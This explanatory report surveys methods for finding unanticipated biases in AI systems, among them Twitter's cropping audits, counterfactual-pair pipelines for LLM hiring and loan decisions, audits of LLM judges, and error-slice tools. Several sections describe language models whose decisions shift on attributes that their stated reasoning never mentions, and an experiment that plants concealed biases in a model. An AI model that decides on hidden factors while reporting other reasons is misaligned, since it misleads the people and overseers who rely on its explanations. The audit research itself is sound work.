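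OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature words became less common in responses from GPT-5.4 Thinking. The withdrawal removed the instructions that brought out the habit of mentioning creatures but left the model's training unchanged. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, which is good evidence that the habit no longer depended on the Nerdy instructions.

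Employees noticed the problem as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI added an instruction there not to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The changes to the reward signal and the training data came too late for GPT-5.5, which was already in training.

Each stage of this account has some evidence behind it, and together the stages make a convincing explanation. The account still lacks an experiment like the one on health labels, comparing two models that differ only in whether their training included the Nerdy reward. The investigation had an unusual advantage because "goblin" is a rare word that a computer can count. There would be no such word to search for if a model gave slightly less encouraging advice to some users.

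### What product teams learn from complaints

Interviews with developers suggest that they do not routinely trace a bias as far as OpenAI did. In interviews and a survey by Holstein and colleagues, practitioners said they worked on fairness in response to particular complaints but looked for security problems in advance. Of the respondents who answered a survey question about fairness problems, 49% said their team had found a possible one in its products.

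Planned tests did find some of these problems. One team building image-captioning software designed its test images to check for biases it could imagine, and found that the software often labelled female doctors as nurses. The team traced this to an imbalance in its training data. But such preparation has limits. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) recounts another case from the same research, in which a team spent months reducing gender and racial bias in a captioning system, then learned after release that it was labelling mosques and synagogues as "churches".

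A team can't tell from one complaint whether it has found a bias or a single mistake. A manager working on translation told Holstein and colleagues that having a hundred examples of a problem would make it much easier to persuade coworkers to fix it. In their survey, 62% of those asked said that tools for finding more instances of a reported problem would be very or extremely useful. Teams may also have little incentive to investigate, since 36% of respondents who rated their team's priorities said fairness was not a priority at all.

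Even a motivated team may lack the data to measure a bias. School rules and privacy laws in the United States often prevent companies from collecting pupils' race or gender. Some teams tried using the demographics of the whole school instead, but a product that only gifted pupils use may reach a very different group. A data scientist working on hiring software described a tool that guessed applicants' sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses. The team rejected it because its guesses were unreliable.

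Among teams that attempted to fix a fairness problem, 73% had tried to collect more training data, which was the most common response. More records of the same kind would not have helped the health algorithm, because the fault was in its label.

### Users as auditors

Users sometimes test a system themselves, which Shen and colleagues call "everyday algorithm auditing." They collected 15 cases. In one, Joy Buolamwini, a researcher, found that face-analysis software would not detect her face, and she later ran a formal study of commercial products. In others, business owners or video makers with no special knowledge of algorithms compared their experiences online.

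*Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022), a later study of how companies involve users in auditing, gives two reasons why experts miss problems that users find. Experts may lack the cultural knowledge to recognise a harm, and some harms arise only when people use a system in ways experts did not foresee.

One of the best-documented user audits examined how Twitter cropped photographs for image previews. A model predicted how likely people were to look at each point in a picture, called its saliency, and the software placed the crop around the highest-scoring point. Twitter said it had tested the model for bias before using it.

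In September 2020 a Twitter user posted pictures of a video call to show that Zoom had failed to recognise a Black colleague's face. Twitter's preview showed only the user, who had lighter skin, even after the user swapped the positions of the two faces. Other people ran their own tests. One put Barack Obama and Mitch McConnell at opposite ends of a long picture, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. Somebody suggested that McConnell's red tie might be the reason, but the preview still showed him when the two men's ties were swapped.

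These simple experiments ruled out position and tie colour as explanations for those photographs, but they could not show how the model treated people in general. *Image Cropping on Twitter* (Yee, Tantipongpipat and Mishra, 2021) describes a more systematic attempt by another user, who ran 92 trials with photographs of lighter- and darker-skinned people. The margin of error for that many trials is about 10 percentage points either way, so only a large preference would be distinguishable from chance.

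Yee and colleagues at Twitter measured the bias on a larger scale. They joined random pairs of celebrity photographs side by side and recorded which face the model scored higher. The celebrities came from four groups (Black women, Black men, white women and white men), and each pair of groups was compared 10,000 times. According to Inquirer's *Twitter finds its AI tends to crop out Black people and men* (2021), the results departed from equal treatment by 8% in favour of women and 4% in favour of white people. A test would need about 1,200 trials to have an 80% chance of detecting a preference of 54% to 46%.

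The average preference for white faces was therefore much weaker than the users' most striking examples suggested. Part of the reason may be what Yee and colleagues call "argmax bias". The software always chose the highest-scoring point, so a tiny difference in scores could decide which face appeared. Everyone who posted the same picture also got the same crop, which made the choice look like a firm rule.

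To look for the cause, Yee and colleagues scored each photograph separately instead of joining them. The preference for white men over Black men reversed, the preference for white women over Black women shrank, and the preference for women over men hardly changed. Since many of the photographs had dark backgrounds, they suggest that lighter skin may have stood out more. The user's 92 trials, which used white backgrounds and favoured Black faces, fit this explanation, though with so few trials the result could be chance.

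Yee and colleagues describe the explanation as speculative. It also concerns what the model responds to in a picture, not how training produced that response. The model was trained on three public datasets, but the researchers did not retrain it with any of them left out.

Twenty months before the Obama pictures, a user complained that Twitter's preview of two women and two men cropped out both women's heads and focused on their chests. Shen and colleagues found that few people joined in and that the complaint had little effect. They could not establish why it drew so much less attention than the complaint about race, but they suggest that the Black Lives Matter movement may have made people more alert to racial bias in 2020.

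Twitter's later analysis did not support the idea that the model favored women's bodies when cropping. Yee and colleagues examined 100 photographs of men and 100 of women, chosen to make full-length pictures more likely. In each group, no more than three crops missed the head, usually because a number on a sports shirt or a badge had scored higher. This small, preliminary check used pictures of celebrities, so it can't rule out the problem in other kinds of photograph. But it shows how users can correctly identify a bad result while misunderstanding its cause.

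### A bounty for biases

In May 2021 Twitter began showing photographs with standard proportions uncropped on its mobile app. That summer, it released the cropping model's code and offered prizes for finding more biases, adapting the "bug bounties" that companies pay for reports of security flaws.

Twitter's *Sharing learnings from the first algorithmic bias bounty challenge* reports that the winning entry altered faces and found that the model gave higher scores to slimmer, younger, lighter-skinned and more feminine ones. The second-place entry found that the model rarely selected people with white hair in group pictures. Another entry found that it favored English over Arabic writing in memes, and another that it favored emojis with lighter skin. Twitter said that some entries concerned groups its earlier work had not addressed, including veterans, religious groups and people with disabilities.

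Researchers could also test attributes that don't belong to a person. *Twitter Algorithmic Bias Report* ran the model on photographs of homes and possessions labelled by household income. The model favoured rooms from poorer households but objects from richer ones, a pattern that a test limited to race and gender could not have found.

The competition lasted a week and attracted more than 30 entries. At the awards ceremony, a member of Twitter's ethics team said that finding all these biases "would have taken us a year". Kayser-Bril, who reported the remark in *Twitter's algorithmic bias bug bounty could be the way forward*, criticized the terms. Five winners shared $7,000 and the other entrants received nothing, whereas the average payment for a single security flaw was more than $10,000. Kayser-Bril also objected that Twitter had opened a relatively unimportant algorithm, which anybody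 could already test by posting pictures, rather than those that choose posts or match users with advertisements.

A bounty gets more people looking for biases, but it may not reveal where a bias came from. Twitter concluded that the model had often learned its biases from the training data, which recorded where people's eyes moved when they looked at pictures. That is a reasonable hypothesis, since the people in those studies may have looked longer at some faces than at others. But the entries Twitter describes showed how the finished model behaved, so testing the hypothesis would require examining the eye-tracking records or retraining the model on different ones. Twitter also said that design choices, such as always using the highest-scoring point, had contributed.

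### Which biases get reported

Published cases are a poor guide to how common unanticipated biases are, because they include only biases that somebody noticed and publicised. Shen and colleagues began with prominent cases they already knew, then searched news and social media for others. They acknowledge that their collection is far from comprehensive, and it could not include a bias that nobody had discussed online.

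Complaints with stronger evidence don't necessarily get more publicity. From about 2011, many small businesses accused the review site Yelp of hiding their good reviews after they refused to buy advertising. Their campaign drew wide attention and led to lawsuits, but the suits failed and nobody proved the bias. Users of Booking.com found that a hotel given the lowest mark in every category still received 2.5 out of 10. A researcher confirmed this with a formal audit, but the case attracted little publicity. Shen and colleagues point out that Yelp had a forum where business owners could discuss their experiences, while Booking.com's users could communicate only through their reviews.

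People are also more likely to notice a bias if they can compare their result with someone else's. The technology entrepreneur David Heinemeier Hansson complained about Apple's credit card after he received a credit limit 20 times higher than his wife's, although the couple filed joint tax returns and she had the better credit score. Most applicants can't make that comparison. A rejected job candidate doesn't see the other candidates' scores and may not know that software was involved. The patients in Obermeyer and colleagues' study could not have discovered the racial gap from their own treatment.

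Researchers could estimate how many biases remain unnoticed by using a method that ecologists use to count animals. Suppose two groups independently search the same model, and one finds 10 biases and the other 12, with 4 in common. The second group has found 4 of the first group's 10, or 40%. If it has also found 40% of all the biases, the total is about 30. The two groups have found 18 different biases between them, so they have missed about 12. Twitter reported that several bounty entries identified similar harms, but not how many, so its published results don't allow this calculation.

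Such an estimate would probably be too low, because both groups would tend to find the same obvious biases. It would also cover only one model, and companies rarely invite the public to search the models that set credit limits or rank patients.

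## Experiments that vary the input to find biases nobody listed

Twitter users who swapped two politicians' ties to see whether the preview changed were improvising a standard experiment. It uses counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of inputs that differ, as far as possible, in only one attribute. If a model's outputs shift consistently across many such pairs, and nothing else changed with the attribute, then the attribute caused the shift. Comparing real applicants can't isolate the cause in this way, because people who differ in one respect usually differ in others.

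Social scientists used the method on people first. Arcuschin and colleagues cite a 2004 field experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers made-up résumés. Those with white-sounding names drew about 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. *Exposing the Unsaid* (Pelossi, Sevastjanova and colleagues, 2026) traces the method's use on language models to CheckList, a testing method that swaps names or places in template sentences. A later dataset, HolisticBias, supplies hundreds of demographic terms to swap. A weakness of templates is that a model may respond to their grammar instead of their meaning.

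### Testing a fixed list: accents

Researchers at the University of Washington tested whether a speaker's accent affects the scores that AI models give in interviews and tests. According to *Accent bias* (Schlosser, 2026), Google's and OpenAI's models gave Chinese and Nigerian speakers lower scores than American and British speakers, although all the speakers read identical words.

When speakers read the same script, none can give better answers than the others, but their recordings can still differ in pitch, pace and quality. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) describes an audit that used voice cloning to produce the same content in six English accents, over 2,880 interactions. An AI judge compared the models' responses two at a time, and responses to Eastern European accents lost to those for every other accent. They were less helpful but no ruder, since 88% of the comparisons of respectfulness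 were ties. When the judge instead picked the best and worst from a group of responses, no accent differed significantly from mainstream American English, so the finding depends partly on how the judge compares responses.

*VIBE* (2026) reports a similar audit and a repeat of it on a second set of recordings, which had 24 speakers, different sentences and different first languages. Both sets ranked the models in much the same order from most to least biased, with a rank correlation of 0.76 (1 would mean an identical order), so quirks of one set are unlikely to have produced the ranking. In the second set, accent mattered most when models gave advice and least when they reviewed job candidates.

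Audits like these can measure an accent bias well, but someone must first suspect that accent matters. To find biases that nobody suspects, an experiment needs another source of attributes to vary.

### Letting a language model write the list

Arcuschin and colleagues automated that step. They gave their pipeline 1,336 résumés paired with a job description, 2,500 synthetic loan applications and 1,500 synthetic university applications. The pipeline sorts each task's inputs into ten clusters of similar texts and takes three from each, so that the sample covers different kinds of applicant. OpenAI's o3 reads these 30 examples and proposes attributes that might sway a biased person. It doesn't see the tested model's decisions, so it can't tailor its proposals to chance patterns in them.

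For each attribute, o3 also writes one instruction for adding it to an application and another for removing it. A cheaper model follows both instructions to produce a pair of applications. Another model inspects sample pairs and rejects the attribute if the edits also change something else. Across the three tasks, o3 proposed 647 attributes. The pipeline discarded 91 as duplicates and another 235, or 42% of the remainder, because of faulty edits, which left 321 to test.

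The pipeline looks for biases that a model does not disclose. Each model writes out its reasoning before deciding, and a separate model checks whether that reasoning cites the attribute being tested as a factor. The pipeline drops an attribute if the reasoning cites it in more than 30% of ordinary responses, or in more than 30% of the pairs where the decision changed.

In one pair of loan applications, a janitor reported an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 called the income exceptionally high for a janitor, raised the possibility of fraud and rejected him. When it described him as African American, the model called the same income strong and approved the loan. A single pair is weak evidence because the models' answers are somewhat random, so even two identical applications can receive different decisions. The pipeline needs many pairs to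 show that ethnicity affects the decisions.

### Separating a bias from chance

The pipeline uses McNemar's test, a statistical test for paired yes-or-no outcomes. Pairs in which both versions get the same decision say nothing about the direction of a bias, so the test ignores them. Let b be the number of pairs in which the model accepts only the version with the attribute, and c the number in which it accepts only the version without it. The test statistic is

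(b − c)² / (b + c)

Suppose a model judges 2,500 pairs of loan applications, and its decision flips in favour of the attribute in 224 pairs and against it in 131. The effect is (224 − 131) / 2,500, or 3.7 percentage points. If the attribute made no difference, about 178 of the 355 flips would be expected to go each way. The test statistic is 93² / 355, or about 24.4, and chance alone would produce a value that large less than once in a million times. The effect size and number of pairs match a real result, Claude Sonnet 4's preference for loan applicants from minority religions, but the split is invented.

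Pairing also makes the test more efficient. Detecting a 3-point gap between two separate groups of applicants takes about 4,400 people in each, as calculated earlier. With pairs, the number needed is roughly

n ≈ q(z₁ + z₂)² / δ²

where q is the share of pairs that flip and the other symbols have the same meaning as before. If 14% of pairs flip, as in the example, about 1,240 pairs are enough.

Because the pipeline tests many attributes, it applies the Bonferroni correction. For the 84 attributes tested in Claude Sonnet 4's loan run, the correction raises the threshold for the statistic from 3.84 to about 11.8. The statistic in the example is well above that threshold.

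To save money, the pipeline starts with about 200 pairs per attribute and doubles the sample at each stage, stopping early when the answer is clear. Checking the results repeatedly raises the risk of a false alarm, so the early thresholds are stricter. Halfway through the inputs, the statistic would have to exceed about 23.6 instead of 11.8. The pipeline also abandons an attribute once its chance of reaching significance falls below 1%. Together, these rules cut the cost by about a third.

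Arcuschin and colleagues also report 95% confidence intervals, and for 17 of the 52 biases they detected, the interval includes zero. This seems to contradict the test, probably because their formula for the intervals treats the two versions as separate groups instead of pairs. In the invented example, an interval that uses the pairing runs from about 2.3 to 5.2 points. With approval rates near 50%, an interval that ignores the pairing is wider, from about 1 to 6.5 points.

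### What the seven models favoured

All seven models date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. The table lists the attributes that shifted the seven models' decisions but did not appear in their reasoning.

| Task | Favoured applicants | Models affected | Effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Women | 5 | 2.8–5.1 |
| Hiring | Black applicants | 5 | 2.7–5.1 |
| Hiring | Spanish speakers | 1 | 4.0 |
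| Loans | Women | 5 | 1.5–2.8 |
| Loans | Ethnic minorities | 2 | 2.0–6.0 |
| Loans | Religious minorities | 1 | 3.7 |
| Loans | Writers of correct English | 3 | 2.1–4.8 |
| Loans | Writers with a formal tone | 2 | 3.3–4.4 |
| Admissions | Women | 3 | 2.6–6.0 |
| Admissions | Ethnic minorities | 4 | 2.6–5.8 |

Every gender effect favoured women, and every race effect favoured minorities. Arcuschin and colleagues count 22 findings for gender and 21 for race, but these are not independent, because many come from testing the same attribute with different edits, such as swapping pronouns or first names.

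Other audits have found the opposite. The University of Washington describes a study in which three language models ranked résumés and favoured white-associated names 85% of the time and female-associated names 11% of the time. The two audits used different models, and one had them rank candidates while the other had them accept or reject each one. Either difference might explain the conflicting results. A bias measured in one system is a poor guide even to the direction of bias in another.

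The effects of the less familiar attributes depended heavily on the task. Spanish had no significant effect when the researchers also tested it on loans and admissions, and formal writing had none in hiring. Correct English raised interview rates by 21.5 points, over three times the largest effect in the table, but the pipeline left it out because the model's reasoning cited it in 79% of responses.

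That exclusion suits the researchers' aim of finding influences that a person reading the model's reasoning would miss. But developers may fail to anticipate a bias even if the model states it openly, and they won't see it unless they read the reasoning. The pipeline can therefore report no biases when some exist. It reported none for Grok 4.1 Fast in admissions, largely because the model discussed applicants' demographics so freely that the pipeline discarded 87% of the attributes before testing them.

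### Testing the pipeline on planted biases

To test the pipeline, Arcuschin and colleagues planted biases in Gemma 3 27B by adding instructions to its prompt. They chose 20 attributes and planted each in both directions, for example favouring men and then favouring women. They instructed the model to hide the bias in half of the 80 cases and to state it in the other half.

The pipeline detected 34 of the 40 hidden biases, all with the correct direction, and filtered out all 40 stated ones, for an overall accuracy of 92.5%. In the six misses, the model's decisions shifted significantly, but the check on its reasoning wrongly marked the bias as disclosed. On a separate sample of 100 responses, that check matched human annotators' judgments 84% of the time.

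These figures overstate how well the pipeline would find an unknown bias. The model had instructions to always approve one kind of applicant and reject the other, whereas the natural biases changed a few decisions in every hundred. The 20 attributes also came from the pipeline's own earlier proposals, so the check did not test whether o3 would have thought of them. A harder test would plant biases through training and have investigators find them without being told what they are, as in audits of models with hidden objectives.

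To check reliability, the researchers ran the loan task five times on Gemma 3 12B with different random seeds. The preference for women appeared in all five runs, the preferences for correct English and formal tone in four, and the preference for ethnic minorities in two. No run contradicted another. But all five runs relied on the same kind of proposals from o3, so their agreement provides little evidence about attributes that o3 tends to overlook.

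### Faulty pairs and missing attributes

The conclusions depend on the quality of the edits. The quality check rejected 65% of the hiring attributes, compared with 20% for loans and 27% for admissions, and some flawed edits still got through. In one published pair about formal tone, the casual applicant wants a holiday loan to "just relax and have some great times", while the formal one wants time for "my family and me" to recharge. The formal version changes the reason for the loan as well as the tone, and a loan officer might reasonably care about the reason.

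The Spanish finding has a similar problem. In one pair, the edit added experience translating documents as well as the words "Fluent in Spanish", so the model may have favored the extra experience. In a separate check on Gemma 3 12B, adding Spanish raised interview rates by 0.7 to 2.6 points, depending on how the edits turned out, and adding skill with equipment raised them by 1.9 to 2.8 points. For that model at least, a preference for Spanish is hard to distinguish from a preference for any extra qualification.

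Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that confounding could even affect the direction of a bias, for example if female names appear alongside jobs that women more often hold. They doubt that confounding explains everything, because the gender and race effects recur across thousands of inputs and models from several companies. This argument is good for those effects but weaker for the Spanish effect, which appeared in one model and one task.

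The pipeline will also miss many small biases. With 1,000 to 2,000 pairs and the usual correction, it has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 4 to 5 points, and a lower chance of detecting anything smaller. The researchers describe their effect sizes as lower bounds because the strict thresholds hide borderline cases. That reasoning applies better to the number of biases than to their sizes, because a small effect tends to pass a strict threshold only when chance has exaggerated it. The reported size of any particular bias may therefore be too high.

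Collecting more data won't reveal a bias involving an attribute that o3 never proposes. The helper model may also have biases that affect which attributes it proposes. Pelossi and colleagues call this risk "circular ambiguity", and their auditing tool lets a person edit the model's word lists before the tests begin. That person can remove bad suggestions and, if knowledgeable, add missing ones, but this brings back some of the dependence on human foresight that automation was meant to reduce.

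### What image generators fill in

An image generator fills in details that its prompt leaves out, and researchers can look for biases in those details. *OpenBias* (2024) uses a language model to read image captions and propose attributes that might be biased. The generator then draws pictures from the captions, and a model that answers questions about images records the attribute in each picture. For the prompt "a person riding a bicycle", the language model might propose the rider's gender. If 90 of 100 pictures showed men, the method would report a strong bias.

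OpenBias measures bias as a departure from a uniform distribution, in which every option is equally common, rather than as a shift between paired inputs. Its results need careful interpretation, because a generator that draws most bananas yellow is biased by this standard. *TIBET* describes a method closer to the hiring experiments. The method proposes attributes for each prompt, then tests them with altered versions of the prompt.

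Later work shows how much the proposal stage can miss. One prompt in *MineTheGap* (2025) describes a hedgehog in a handwoven rattan basket. OpenBias proposed animal type and basket material as possible biases, then discarded both because the caption already specified them. It therefore failed to report a bias that MineTheGap's own score had flagged. *AutoDebias* (2025) reports that its detector reached 91.6% accuracy on a set of known biases, against 31.1% for OpenBias. The comparison favours AutoDebias because its developers designed the benchmark, which includes fine details, such as spiky hair, that OpenBias was not built to detect.

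*Open-DeBias* (2025) brings the same idea back to text by having a language model read image captions and suggest biases to test in question-answering systems. The model suggested about nine categories per caption, many of them outside the usual social groups. More suggestions widen the search, but each still has to be tested to see whether it matters.

### Finding biases in AI judges

Developers increasingly use language models as judges to decide which of two answers is better. The models' judgments help rank models and select training data, so a judge's bias can affect other systems. *BiasScope* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) starts with seven known judge biases, such as a preference for longer answers, and uses them to find more.

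The method works on pairs of answers, one correct and one wrong. A "teacher" model rewrites the wrong answer to exploit a known bias, while trying to keep it wrong. When the judge picks the rewritten answer, it has to explain its choice and then elaborate on that explanation. The teacher reads the explanations, names any new biases it finds in them and merges duplicates. It then rewrites every wrong answer in a separate test set to exploit each new bias. If the judge makes more mistakes than before, the method adds that bias to the list for the next round.

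In up to four rounds, the method validated 14 to 48 new biases in each of seven small judges. One was "novelty bias", a tendency to overvalue new or unusual information. Rewritten answers raised the judges' error rates by an average of 6.9 percentage points.

The number of biases is less certain than the average effect. Lai and colleagues accept a bias if the error rate rises by any amount, without testing whether the rise is larger than chance would produce. A rewrite with no real effect would pass about half the time. The weakest judge, whose initial error rate of 48.6% was close to guessing, had the most validated biases, at 48. The researchers infer that stronger models have fewer biases. That may be right, but part of the pattern could be noise. Since the same judge sees both versions of each answer, McNemar's test with a correction for multiple tests would have addressed this.

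The rewritten answers also tended to be longer, and judges often prefer long answers. To check whether length explained the errors, the researchers used a different test set and cut the rewritten answers back to roughly their original length. For a judge built on Meta's Llama, rewriting had raised the error rate from 24.9% to 46.4%, and cutting lowered it to 27.9%. For one built on Mistral, the rate rose from 34.7% to 54.7%, then fell to 36.1%. Cutting removed most of the increase, but Lai and colleagues conclude that length is not the main cause because some of it remained. Cutting an answer can also remove whatever else appealed to the judge, so this check can't show how much length contributed.

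Another check supports the method more strongly. If the teacher had accidentally corrected the wrong answers, the judge's apparent mistakes would have been correct judgments. But the share of supposedly wrong answers that matched the correct one rose only from 6.6% to 8.5%, too little to explain the increase in errors.

Some of the biases affected much larger models. The researchers used ten biases found in the weakest judge to build a harder test, on which GPT-4o chose the wrong answer 74.7% of the time and Doubao-Seed-1.6 20.4%. The test included only examples that had already fooled another model, Qwen3-32B, so these rates show that the biases can transfer but don't measure how often judges err in ordinary use.

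This method starts from known biases, so it probably tends to find related ones, whereas o3's proposals for hiring started from the applications themselves. But the judge's mistakes give the teacher direct evidence of what influenced the judge, which o3 never had. A team could use both methods, since they are likely to miss different biases.

### From an attribute to an origin

These experiments change only the input to a finished model, so they don't show which data or which stage of training made an attribute matter. *GradBias* (D'Incà, Peruzzo and colleagues, 2024) explains biases in image generators by measuring how much each word of a prompt contributes to them. This helps a user reword the prompt, but it doesn't trace the bias to the training that taught the generator to respond to that word.

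Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that safety training meant to prevent discrimination may have overcorrected, producing the preferences for women and minorities, but they have no direct evidence. Testing this would require comparing a model before and after that training.

They made one similar comparison, between QwQ-32B, which was trained with reinforcement learning to improve its reasoning, and the related Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. On loans, the pipeline found the same number of undisclosed biases in each model, but not the same ones. For example, formal tone affected Qwen2.5 but did not appear among QwQ's results. The extra training might have removed that preference, but its absence from a single run is weak evidence, because the pipeline missed formal tone in one of its five runs on Gemma 3 12B.

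Fixing a bias doesn't show where it came from either. Lai and colleagues trained the Mistral judge on preference data in which the wrong answers had the features favored by the biases they had found. Its error rate fell from 14.3% to 13.3%, whereas training on the unaltered data raised it to 20.6%. The altered examples trained the judge not to favor those features, whatever had caused it to do so.

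Input experiments can still help with tracing by defining the attribute more precisely. To test whether the Spanish effect was about language skills, Arcuschin and colleagues also tried French, German and Mandarin, using 200 pairs per language in each of four models. Spanish raised interview rates by 3.5 to 5 points. French and German changed them by between −2.5 and 2 points, and Mandarin had a large effect in only one model. This suggests that the models respond to an ethnic or cultural association with Spanish, which would give an investigator something more specific to look for in the training data. The evidence is tentative because none of the effects remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, and the four models did not include QwQ-32B, the model in which the pipeline had found the bias.

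## Searching a model's errors for groups that fail together

An investigator with no particular attribute in mind can look for what a model's mistakes have in common. If most of them occur in a few kinds of cases, the model may have a bias that nobody thought to test for.

### Paying people to find confident errors

Attenberg and colleagues built a game, Beat the Machine, that paid people to find web pages a classifier got wrong. They tried it on a hate speech classifier and an adult content classifier.

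In the first version, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, earned 1 cent for every five web addresses they submitted and up to 50 cents for each one the classifier got wrong. Trusted judges took up to a few hours to decide the correct answers, so workers couldn't tell whether their ideas were working. When the researchers began showing workers the classifier's answer immediately, workers responded by submitting mostly harmless pages that the classifier had flagged, because these were easier to find than the hateful pages it had missed. Some submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong.

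The final version had separate tasks for missed pages and false alarms. The bonus rose with the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer, reaching the full 50 cents when that confidence was nearly 100%.

For comparison, student interns checked pages sampled evenly across confidence scores, which turns up more errors than sampling pages at random. They found errors in 9% of the pages checked for hate speech and 16% of those checked for adult content. Among the pages that workers submitted, the error rates were 27% for hate speech and just over 25% for adult content. A quarter of the errors that workers found were offensive pages that the classifier had labeled harmless with 100% confidence.

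To see whether these errors followed a pattern, the researchers trained a new model to tell the missed pages from the false alarms. It did well on pages it had not been trained on, which suggests that the errors were systematic. It did poorly on the errors from the students' sample, so the two searches found different faults. But a worker who has found one page the model gets wrong may look for others like it, which would make the errors seem more alike than they are.

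The game can find only what its players think of. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* describes a method that gives workers more guidance. The method learns simple rules that approximate a model's confident predictions, then turns each rule into a challenge for the workers.

### Spending a limited labelling budget

Lakkaraju and colleagues automated the choice of which cases to check, so people only have to supply the correct answers. Their method needs no access to the model's workings or training data. The investigator picks a class in which mistakes are costly, such as "cat", and collects the test cases that the model put in that class with more than 65% confidence. People must then label cases to find the errors, but the budget covers only some of the cases.

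The first step divides the cases into groups that a short rule can describe. A standard program lists candidate rules, such as "contains this word and lacks that one". The method then repeatedly picks the rule that covers the most remaining cases relative to a penalty. Shorter rules have a lower penalty. So do rules whose cases resemble each other, and differ from those in other groups, in both their features and the model's confidence.

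The second step treats the groups like slot machines with unknown payouts, which statisticians call a multi-armed bandit problem. The method labels one case from each group, then keeps choosing the group with the highest value of

average payoff + √(2 ln N / n)

Here N is the number of cases labelled so far and n is the number from that group. A case scores 1 if it is a confident error and 0 if not, minus a penalty for labelling. The second term is large for groups that the method has rarely sampled.

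Suppose the method has found 6 errors in 10 cases from one group and 1 error in 2 cases from another. Ignoring labelling costs, the first group scores 0.60 + 0.70 = 1.30 and the second scores 0.50 + 1.58 = 2.08. The method tries the second group next, although its error rate so far is lower. A group with many errors eventually runs out of cases, so the full formula also gives old results less weight as the method uses them up.

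Lakkaraju and colleagues tested the method on four datasets whose training portions had known gaps.

| Data | Cases | Gap in the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Positive and negative sentences about films | 10,000 | Some kinds of negative sentence missing |
| Subjective and objective sentences about films | 10,000 | Some kinds of sentence missing |
| Amazon reviews | 50,000 | Only electronics, while the test used books |
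| Photographs of cats and dogs | 25,000 | Only black dogs, and no black cats |

The method could request labels for 20% of the confident predictions. On three datasets, its bandit rule came closer than the other methods to an ideal search that always chose the best group, but on the Amazon reviews, a standard bandit rule did slightly better. In the photographs, the method repeatedly sampled groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs, which the model mistook for cats, and requested fewer labels for white cats, which were in the model's training data.

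These tests are favourable because whole categories were missing from the training data and the recorded features could describe them. *Do Not Trust a Model Because It is Confident* (Galici, Käser and colleagues, 2023) gives an invented example in which the recorded features are not enough. A model predicts who will pass a maths course. Most students in its training data already knew the material, so it associates little time spent on videos with success. It predicts with high confidence that a struggling student who watched few videos will pass, and the student fails. Because nobody recorded prior knowledge, a rule based on the recorded features can't separate this student from those who didn't need the videos.

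Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, object that a 65% threshold counts too many ordinary mistakes as discoveries. If a model's confidence scores are accurate, 20% of its predictions at 80% confidence should be wrong. They therefore divide the number of errors found by the number expected:

errors found / sum of (1 − confidence)

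A search that labels 50 predictions made with 80% confidence should find 10 errors by chance. If it finds 10, the ratio of actual to expected errors is 1, and the search has shown nothing new about the model. A ratio of 2, from 20 errors, suggests a weak spot. The objection that the errors were to be expected applies less to the most serious ones found in Beat the Machine, since a model should make no errors at 100% confidence.

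### Slices and how Domino finds them

Later methods look for a slice, a group of cases that share a feature and that a model handles unusually badly. In the invented example below, a model identifies animals in 10,000 photographs.

| Photographs | Number | Mistakes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taken at night | 400 | 160 | 60% |
| Taken by day | 9,600 | 340 | 96.5% |
| All | 10,000 | 500 | 95% |

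The overall accuracy of 95% hides the poor result at night. A random sample of 50 photographs would include about two night scenes, but a random sample of 50 mistakes would include about 16, so the pattern is much easier to notice when starting from the mistakes.

If somebody had recorded the time of each photograph, a simple table would reveal the slice. Domino (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) is a method for cases where that information is missing. It first uses a model trained on images paired with text to turn each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. Images and phrases with similar meanings get similar numbers.

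Domino then sorts the images into clusters, using both their content and the model's errors. It looks for clusters that make the data as probable as possible, where the probability of an image under cluster j is

P(j) × P(embedding | j) × [P(true label | j) × P(predicted label | j)]^γ

A higher γ gives more weight to the type of error and less to how the images look. In the invented example, night photographs of foxes that the model classifies as dogs could form a cluster because they look alike and have the same true and predicted labels.

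To describe a cluster, Domino averages the cluster's embeddings and subtracts the average for its most common class, which leaves what distinguishes the cluster from the rest of that class. It then picks the closest match from a list of thousands of phrases, which for the foxes might be "night".

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings where they knew which slice it should find, covering photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. It found 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, the phrase it ranked first was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on why the model did badly on the slice. The researchers warn that such tools could give developers a false sense of security.

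### Checking that a slice is real

A slice is useful only if people draw the right conclusion from it. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) showed 15 computer science students groups of photographs in which a model had often failed to detect an object, such as a train or broccoli. Twenty of the groups came from Domino, 20 came from another method called PlaneSpot, and 20 were random samples of the model's mistakes. Three students saw each group and wrote down what kind of picture they thought the model did poorly on.

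The researchers then gathered pictures matching each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 points below the model's average for that object. Of the 136 descriptions with enough matching pictures, 73% of those based on Domino's groups were correct, compared with 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for the random mistakes. Only Domino's advantage over the random mistakes was statistically significant.

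Students' descriptions were no more likely to be correct when the group looked consistent. When at least 15 of the 20 pictures matched a student's description, the description was correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions based on Domino or PlaneSpot. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the methods pick out the failures within a group and leave out the successes. For example, if a model misses 10 of 100 stop signs in snow and a method shows only those 10, snow looks like a serious problem even though the model detects the other 90.

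All three students gave the same description for only 25% of the groups that Domino and PlaneSpot chose, and each gave a different one for 30%. A team should therefore treat a description as a hypothesis and test it on new cases, including ones the model gets right.

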